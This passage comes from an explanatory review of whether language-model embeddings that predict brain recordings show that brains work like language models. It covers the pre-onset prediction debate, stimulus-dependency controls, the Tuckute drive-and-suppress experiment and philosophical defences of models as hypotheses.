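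The problem with random splits applies less to Caucheteux and King's study, because they used isolated sentences and split them in blocks. A word's position in the sentence is a more serious possible explanation for the scores. It explained much of the result in the electrode recordings that Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed, where people also read isolated sentences word by word. Untrained networks reached about two fifths of the trained networks' scores, so something simpler than learned language contributes. Adding word position to the regressions would show how much of the rest it explains.

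*Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* (Caucheteux, Gramfort and King, 2023), published a year later by the same group, makes the bolder claim that the brain predicts at several timescales at once. It uses fMRI data from 304 people listening to stories. As Antonello and Huth describe the preprint, adding embeddings of future words to those of the present context improved predictions of brain activity. They remain sceptical, because information about future words can help predict brain activity even if the brain generated that information for some other purpose. The same doubt applies to the third study, where researchers have tested it more directly.

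### Brain activity before a word

Goldstein and colleagues claim "direct evidence for the continuous engagement of the brain in next-word prediction". They measured pre-onset encoding, and their argument is missing the premise that only a brain that had already predicted the word could produce such encoding.

Dependencies between neighbouring words offer another route. Suppose, in a simplified case with one number per word, that the numbers for neighbouring words correlate at 0.3, and that brain activity correlates at 0.2 with the number for the word the person is hearing. Suppose also that the brain predicts nothing. The next word's number will still correlate with current brain activity at about

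0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

These values are invented. A correlation of 0.06 is small, but Goldstein and colleagues' main analysis included 4,843 words, and with that many independent observations, chance correlations mostly stay within about 0.03 of zero. So the regression would find a "prediction" that comes only from the structure of the language.

Goldstein and colleagues knew of this problem and still found pre-onset encoding after controlling for it. In *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) asked whether the effect would also remain after such controls in a system that cannot predict.

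They began by reproducing the effect in two sets of MEG recordings. In one, three people each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories, and in the other, 27 people listened to about an hour of shorter stories. In both sets, upcoming words predicted brain activity recorded before those words were heard. In the Holmes recordings, the effect was also stronger for words that were easy for GPT-2 to predict, by 17 to 46% depending on the person.

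Schönmann and colleagues then replaced the brain recordings with the sound of the speech, described by its loudness and its energy in eight frequency bands. A sound recording cannot predict the next word, but embeddings of upcoming words still predicted the preceding sound above chance. In natural speech, the predictions were better for predictable words. Both results also appeared when the researchers replaced the brain data with static embeddings of the words themselves. They appeared again with the podcast that Goldstein and colleagues' patients had heard.

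The controls failed the same test. After Schönmann and colleagues removed repeated word pairs, random numbers assigned to each word still predicted the sound before it. They also removed from each embedding everything a linear regression could predict from the previous word's embedding. This eliminated the dependency among the embeddings but not the link with the preceding sound. As long as an embedding identifies a word, the regression that predicts the sound can relearn what usually comes before that word. For example, a noun often follows a short, unstressed word such as "the".

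The 27-person recordings, which used computer-generated speech, strengthen the case. In these recordings, predictable words had no reliable advantage in either the brain data or the sound. The smaller amount of data per person might explain the missing effect in the brain, but Schönmann and colleagues find it more convincing that the brain results follow the structure of the stimulus.

Goldstein and colleagues had two further controls. In one, the previous word and the upcoming word together predicted brain activity before the upcoming word's onset better than the previous word alone. But speakers adjust the end of one word to suit the start of the next, and many say "the" differently before "apple" than before "pear". The sound can therefore contain information about the next word that the previous word's identity does not, and the activity of a brain that registers the sound without predicting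 the next word would contain it too.

The other control looks harder to explain away. When GPT-2 guessed wrongly, brain activity before the word matched the wrong guess, which the listener never heard. Goldstein and colleagues say this "unequivocally" separates prediction from later comprehension. It shows that activity before and after the word has different content. However, GPT-2 computes its guess from the preceding words, so the guess carries information about them, as do the volunteers' guesses. If the brain was still processing those words, its activity could match the guess even if it had not made that guess. Schönmann and colleagues' published tests concern the other controls, but researchers could use the same method here to check whether embeddings of wrong guesses also predict the preceding sound.

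Schönmann and colleagues did not reanalyse the patients' electrode recordings, and they don't deny that the brain predicts words. They show that pre-onset encoding can arise without prediction, but not how much of it does in the patients' data. They suggest testing whether upcoming words predict brain activity better than they predict the stimulus itself, which would mean the brain is adding something. MEG recordings did not pass this test, but MEG is noisy, and noise lowers the score for brain activity but not for the stimulus, so recordings from electrodes on the brain might do better.

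In *Reassessing prediction in the brain* (2024), Azizpour and colleagues examined what form a prediction would take. They found pre-onset encoding in MEG but no stable code shared by activity before and after a word begins, and concluded that the early signal is not the word's usual representation activated in advance. A published peer review of the paper accepts that result but notes that the brain could hold its predictions in a different format, such as a spread of probabilities over possible meanings.

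In *Language Models* (2026), a commentary on the Schönmann study, Antonello cites Guest and Martin's 2023 paper among the warnings against drawing conclusions about mechanism from encoding studies. Antonello also suggests that the original result depended on contextual embeddings, which can contain information about future words. This is only partly right, because Goldstein and colleagues' main pre-onset tests used static embeddings and random numbers.

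Their claim that the brain represents words in context is better supported than their claim about prediction. The researchers reduced GPT-2's embeddings and a combination of static embeddings for the ten preceding words to 50 numbers each, and GPT-2's embeddings better predicted brain activity before a word. A list of recent words therefore doesn't explain GPT-2's advantage. The finding is evidence of shared information, but it doesn't show how the brain combines the words.

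### A stricter test that few models could enter

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) went further and required a model to pass several tests at once. The model's features had to predict held-out recordings better than controls such as time-shifted or random features. The pattern of its matches across brain sites had to resemble that of another brain. Removing a specific kind of information had to do the most harm to the predictions matched to that information. Scores also had to be high enough relative to the reliability of the recordings. All 146 combined comparisons failed, and in each case controls explained the apparent match.

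The prediction test provides little evidence about studies with strong scores, because only 35 of its 414 comparisons had a positive raw correlation. In the rest, there was no match for the controls to explain. A single MEG dataset supplied 378 of the comparisons. The models were also small, the largest having about 1.7 billion parameters, and Jia warns against generalising to other models.

Jia checked that the method could detect real structure. Artificial signals passed all the tests, and in one electrode dataset, the activity patterns from one recording session passed when used as a "model" of another. But in recordings of people listening to a podcast, one person's brain failed as a model of another's on all nine measures. A language model's failure on a test that a human brain also fails is weak evidence that the model works differently from a brain.

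## How have researchers who use language models to study the brain replied?

The researchers who ran the three studies do not appear to have answered Guest and Martin point by point. Several of them have since restated or narrowed their claims, or run new experiments relevant to the objection. Other researchers have defended the scientific use of language models more generally, mostly in reply to other critics.

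*Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, published in *Neuron* in October 2026, comes closest to a reply. Samuel Nastase, Zaid Zada and Uri Hasson, who also worked on the Goldstein study, wrote it with Adele Goldberg, a linguist at Princeton.

### A concession and a narrower claim

Before presenting their evidence, Nastase and colleagues say that if an encoding model's linear mapping from a language model's embeddings predicts brain activity, then the language model captures some features of the stimulus or task that the brain activity also encodes. They add that this alone does not show that the brain uses a similar architecture or algorithm. More specific claims, they say, require experiments that can tell competing models apart and theory-driven comparisons between models. They cite Guest and Martin at this point, along with Antonello and Huth, so they agree with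 the critics on the central inference.

Nastase and colleagues defend the claim that brains and language models have converged on a similar representational format, "a distributed, high-dimensional population code". In a population code, a pattern of activity across many neurons, rather than any single neuron, represents a word. "High-dimensional" means that the pattern can vary in many independent ways. They contrast this view with a tradition in linguistics, going back to Noam Chomsky, in which the mind applies rules to discrete symbols and handles sound, grammar and meaning separately.

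Some of their evidence comes from the brain alone, without comparing its code to a language model's. Recordings from language areas show that individual neurons respond to a mixture of linguistic features and that their responses depend on context. Neuroscientists have also found population codes throughout the brain, including in areas for vision and movement.

Most of the other evidence comes from encoding studies. In *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain*, Kumar, Sumers and colleagues (2024) predicted fMRI responses to stories from the computations of attention heads in BERT, a language model that learned to fill in hidden words. Attention heads are the components that let one word's representation draw on other words. Their computations predicted brain activity much better than labels for the grammatical relations between words did.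 Other researchers have found that the same brain areas respond to sentence structure and meaning. Nastase and colleagues conclude that the brain does not separate grammar from meaning.

In a newer experiment, Goldstein and colleagues used Whisper, a model that turns speech into text, to predict brain activity recorded with implanted electrodes during about 100 hours of natural conversation. Embeddings from the part of Whisper that processes speech predicted activity best in areas for hearing and articulation, while those from the part that produces text did so in higher language areas. Both predicted activity far better than phonemes (the basic speech sounds) or parts of speech did. Zada and colleagues recorded brain activity from pairs of epilepsy patients as they talked face to face. Using GPT-2's embeddings, they could trace a word's content in the speaker's brain just before the speaker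 said it, and in the listener's brain after the word began.

Nastase and colleagues make more cautious claims about prediction than those in the 2022 study. They say the nature of pre-onset encoding is actively debated. They accept that activity before a word does not share a simple code with activity after it, and propose that the brain holds graded expectations about many possible words without settling on one. This proposal fits the recordings, but a shared code would have fitted a simpler version of prediction equally well. The lack of a simple shared code is therefore more useful for choosing between kinds of prediction than for showing that the brain predicts.

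### Does the claim stay within the concession?

The claim about format mostly withstands Guest and Martin's critique, because it rests partly on recordings of neurons that involve no language model. But it is a weak claim. If population codes are nearly everywhere in the brain, having one does not distinguish a language model from a network trained on photographs or proteins. Guest and Martin made a similar complaint about explanations that appeal only to nonlinear transformations.

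Nastase and colleagues also make a more informative claim, that the two codes have a similar geometry, meaning similar distances, angles and neighbourhoods among the patterns for different words. If a linear mapping predicts brain activity for words left out of the fitting, then some relations between words do carry over from model to brain, but distances may not. For example, a model might place four words on a square, with "man" at (0, 0), "woman" at (0, 1), "king" at (1, 0) and "queen" at (1, 1). "King" is then equally far from "man" and "queen". If the brain's code stretches the first axis threefold and halves the second, "king" is 3 units from "man" but only 0.5 from "queen". A regression would still predict the brain's code perfectly, because stretching or shrinking an axis only changes a weight. Measures that compare distances directly, such as the one Schrimpf and colleagues used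 as a check, test this claim better.

In the article's conclusion, Nastase and colleagues go further and write that the success of language models is rooted in "the same computational principles that govern biological brains". The principles they have in mind are encoding language in a high-dimensional space and learning the statistical patterns of language in context. The second is a claim about learning, but most of the recordings come from people who had learned their language long before. Nastase and colleagues also list the learning rule, the objective and the training data among the differences between models and brains, and they call the role of prediction in children's learning an active area of research.

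Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues, some of whom also wrote the 2021 study, report in *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* (2024) that models still predict brain responses when trained on about as much language as a child hears. This answers the objection that models need vastly more text than that to match the brain, but it does not show that children learn from language the way the models do.

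A defender could read "principles" loosely enough to leave architecture and algorithm open, but Nastase and colleagues also use the principles to argue against rule-based linguistics, suggesting that the brain may not need the constructs of formal grammar. Whether it needs them depends on how the brain computes, which the concession leaves open. They themselves warn that researchers can decode grammatical structure from a model's activations even if that structure does not drive the model's computations. The same caution applies when embeddings predict brain activity.

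The comparison with phonemes and parts of speech does not settle this either. Those labels are short lists of categories, while an embedding contains hundreds of numbers that also reflect which word it is and what came before. The embedding could predict brain activity better because it carries more information. A fairer comparison would use a rule-based model with equally rich features, such as the successive states of a program that works out a sentence's grammatical structure.

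### Raising and lowering brain activity on purpose

Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, used an encoding model to choose what people would read. The team included Martin Schrimpf and Evelina Fedorenko from the 2021 study. Five people first read 1,000 varied six-word sentences during fMRI. For each sentence, the researchers averaged the response over each person's left-hemisphere language network and then across people. They fitted a ridge regression to predict this average from the activations of GPT2-XL's layer 22. On held-out sentences, the predictions correlated with the responses at 0.38, against a noise ceiling of 0.56.

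They then used the regression to predict responses to about 1.8 million sentences from nine collections of text. They picked the 250 with the highest predicted responses ("drive" sentences, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will") and the 250 with the lowest ("suppress" sentences, such as "We were sitting on the couch"). New participants read these sentences, along with sentences from the original 1,000 as a baseline.

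| Experiment | New participants | Drive sentences, compared with baseline | Suppress sentences, compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences in mixed order | 3 | 85.7% higher | 97.5% lower |
| Sentences of one kind grouped together | 4 | 12.9% higher | 56.6% lower |

The effects went in the same direction in both experiments, but their sizes differ greatly and the samples are small. The percentages in the first row make the shifts look larger than they were, because the average response to a baseline sentence was small compared with how much responses varied. Both shifts were just under 0.3 standard deviations. In the first experiment, predicted and actual responses to individual sentences correlated at 0.43 overall and 0.30 for the baseline sentences alone. The researchers estimated that a perfect model could have reached 0.62 and 0.39, given the noise and the differences between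 people.

This is a harder test than fitting recordings. In most encoding studies, researchers train and test the regression on the same person and on similar text. Tuckute and colleagues tested the same regression on new people, using sentences whose predicted responses lay far outside the range of the training set. If the regression had only fit quirks of the original five brains or sentences, it would probably have failed. The study also avoids two of the problems with the 2021 scores, because its sentences were not grouped into passages and all had six words, so sentence length cannot explain the effect.

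Tuckute and colleagues controlled only the overall level of brain activity, and many systems could rank sentences by how much activity each one causes, so it remains open whether the model works the way the brain does. Similarly, a dietitian can use a table of foods to raise or lower someone's blood sugar, although the table works nothing like a pancreas. The researchers say their method requires the model to resemble the brain in its representations but not in its implementation.

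The result may not require even that. The researchers asked other volunteers to rate the sentences, and ratings of how common a sentence seemed correlated with responses to the baseline sentences at −0.41. That is stronger than the encoding model's 0.30, though the comparison favours the ratings because the researchers averaged responses over ten people for the ratings and three for the model. A measure can therefore predict brain responses without resembling the process that produces them. But encoding models based only on surprisal, a measure of how improbable each word is, predicted responses substantially worse than those based on GPT2-XL's activations, so the activations carry more relevant information than surprisal does.

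The experiment taught the researchers that the brain's language network responds most strongly to sentences of middling grammaticality and plausibility, and less to both ordinary sentences and near-nonsense. Tuckute and colleagues suggest that a stimulus has to look enough like language to engage the network, and that once it does, the response grows with how hard the stimulus is to process. The finding holds whether or not GPT2-XL works like a brain. Researchers could test mechanisms by using the same method to find sentences for which two rival models predict opposite responses.

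### Models as a source of hypotheses

Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who study language with computational models and did not take part in the three brain studies, offer a broader defence. In *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025), they call language models "model systems and working proofs of concept" for theories in which people learn language from use and grammatical knowledge comes in degrees. Biologists use fruit flies as model systems in a similar sense, to develop ideas they can test in other animals. Futrell and Mahowald do not think language models replace linguistic theory.

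The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* invited commentaries on the article, and Futrell and Mahowald (2026) answered 25 of them in April in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* Two of the commentaries, by Resnik and by Nair and Phillips, raise an objection close to Guest and Martin's. Both use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for describing a system: the problem it solves, the algorithm it follows, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. A language model that matches human behaviour may solve the same problem as a person, but the match does not show that it follows the same algorithm.

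Resnik imagines aliens who learn to produce language by reading everything that people have ever written, and asks why anyone would expect their brains to work like ours. One possible reason is the contravariance principle, which holds that the harder a task is, the fewer good ways there are to do it. Resnik doubts that it applies, partly because language breaks down into very distinct subproblems. Futrell and Mahowald reply that psycholinguists have exaggerated this division, and that people largely process sound, grammar and meaning together. They also point to vision, where they see striking parallels between neural networks and the brain.

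Futrell and Mahowald concede that convergence may be possible in theory and still not happen, but they argue that the aliens would be worth studying even then. Resnik had mentioned that sharks find prey by sensing electric fields while dolphins use echoes. Futrell and Mahowald answer that if dolphins were scientists, they would learn a lot from sharks whose brains were easy to probe. Studying the sharks would make them question their assumptions about what catching prey requires.

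This is a good reason to study language models, and anyone who gives it largely accepts the objection. The dolphin scientists would get new hypotheses from the sharks, but they would have to examine dolphins to find out which were true. Guest and Martin don't object to this use of networks. Researchers still disagree about how likely such a hypothesis is to be right before anyone has tested it on people. Futrell and Mahowald are more optimistic than Resnik, and the contravariance principle alone can't settle the matter, because nobody knows how many good ways there are to learn a language.

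### Explaining why, and showing what is possible

Networks may also help to explain why the brain has a certain property, even if they explain little about how the brain works. *Using artificial neural networks to ask 'why' questions of minds and brains* (Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs, 2023) proposes looking for properties that people share with networks optimised for the same task. People may have such a property because it helps with the task. Kanwisher co-wrote the 2021 study, but this article came out within weeks of Guest and Martin's and is not a reply to it.

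Multiple realizability weakens this argument less than it weakens claims about mechanism. If two systems with very different parts develop the same property when they learn the same task, the task is more likely than the parts to be the reason. But researchers also need to show that networks trained on other tasks lack the property. The successes that Kanwisher and colleagues highlight are in vision and hearing. For language, the corresponding claim would be that the brain represents language as it does because it learned to predict words. Antonello and Huth's findings are a reason not to draw that conclusion yet, because features suited to translation also predicted brain activity.

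*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026) draws on a distinction in the philosophy of science between how-possibly and how-actually explanations. A how-possibly explanation shows one way something could come about, while a how-actually explanation identifies the mechanism that produces it. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation is a standard example of a how-possibly explanation. Simulated residents moved if fewer than about a third of their neighbours were like them, and segregated areas still formed. The model shows that segregation can arise without strong prejudice, but it does not explain the history of any real city.

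In the same way, Suzuki and Sugawara argue, language models can test claims about what learning a language requires. Some linguists hold that children could not acquire complex grammar from what they hear without strong innate constraints. A model that acquires it without such constraints is a possible counterexample, even if it has nothing in common with a brain. The evidence so far is mixed. Suzuki and Sugawara cite one study in which many models did poorly on several complex constructions, and another in which models judged sentences in line with their hierarchical structure.

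For how-actually explanations, they adopt two requirements from Cao and Yamins. The model must take the same kind of input as people and broadly predict their behaviour, and its internal states must map onto the brain's through the same kind of transformation that maps one person's brain onto another's. They judge that current language models meet neither requirement yet. On the first, they note that the models learn from far more text than children do, and that the models' surprisal underestimates how hard people find sentences such as "The horse raced past the barn fell". On the second, they cite the reanalysis by Feghhi and colleagues and add that the stages of language processing in the brain are too poorly understood to say what a successful mapping would look like, whereas vision researchers can check a network's layers against a known sequence of brain areas.

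This standard might still be too lenient, because Guest and Martin's digital and clockwork clocks could meet both requirements. That result would be acceptable to someone who describes a mechanism abstractly, since both clocks count elapsed time, but not to someone who wants to know whether a clock needs winding.

Suzuki and Sugawara place models on a continuum from how-possibly to how-actually explanations, and they see relating models to brain activity as a way to move towards the how-actually end. A how-possibly explanation doesn't need brain scores. For example, a model that learned grammar from text alone would refute the claim that grammar can't be learned that way, even if its activations did not predict brain activity.
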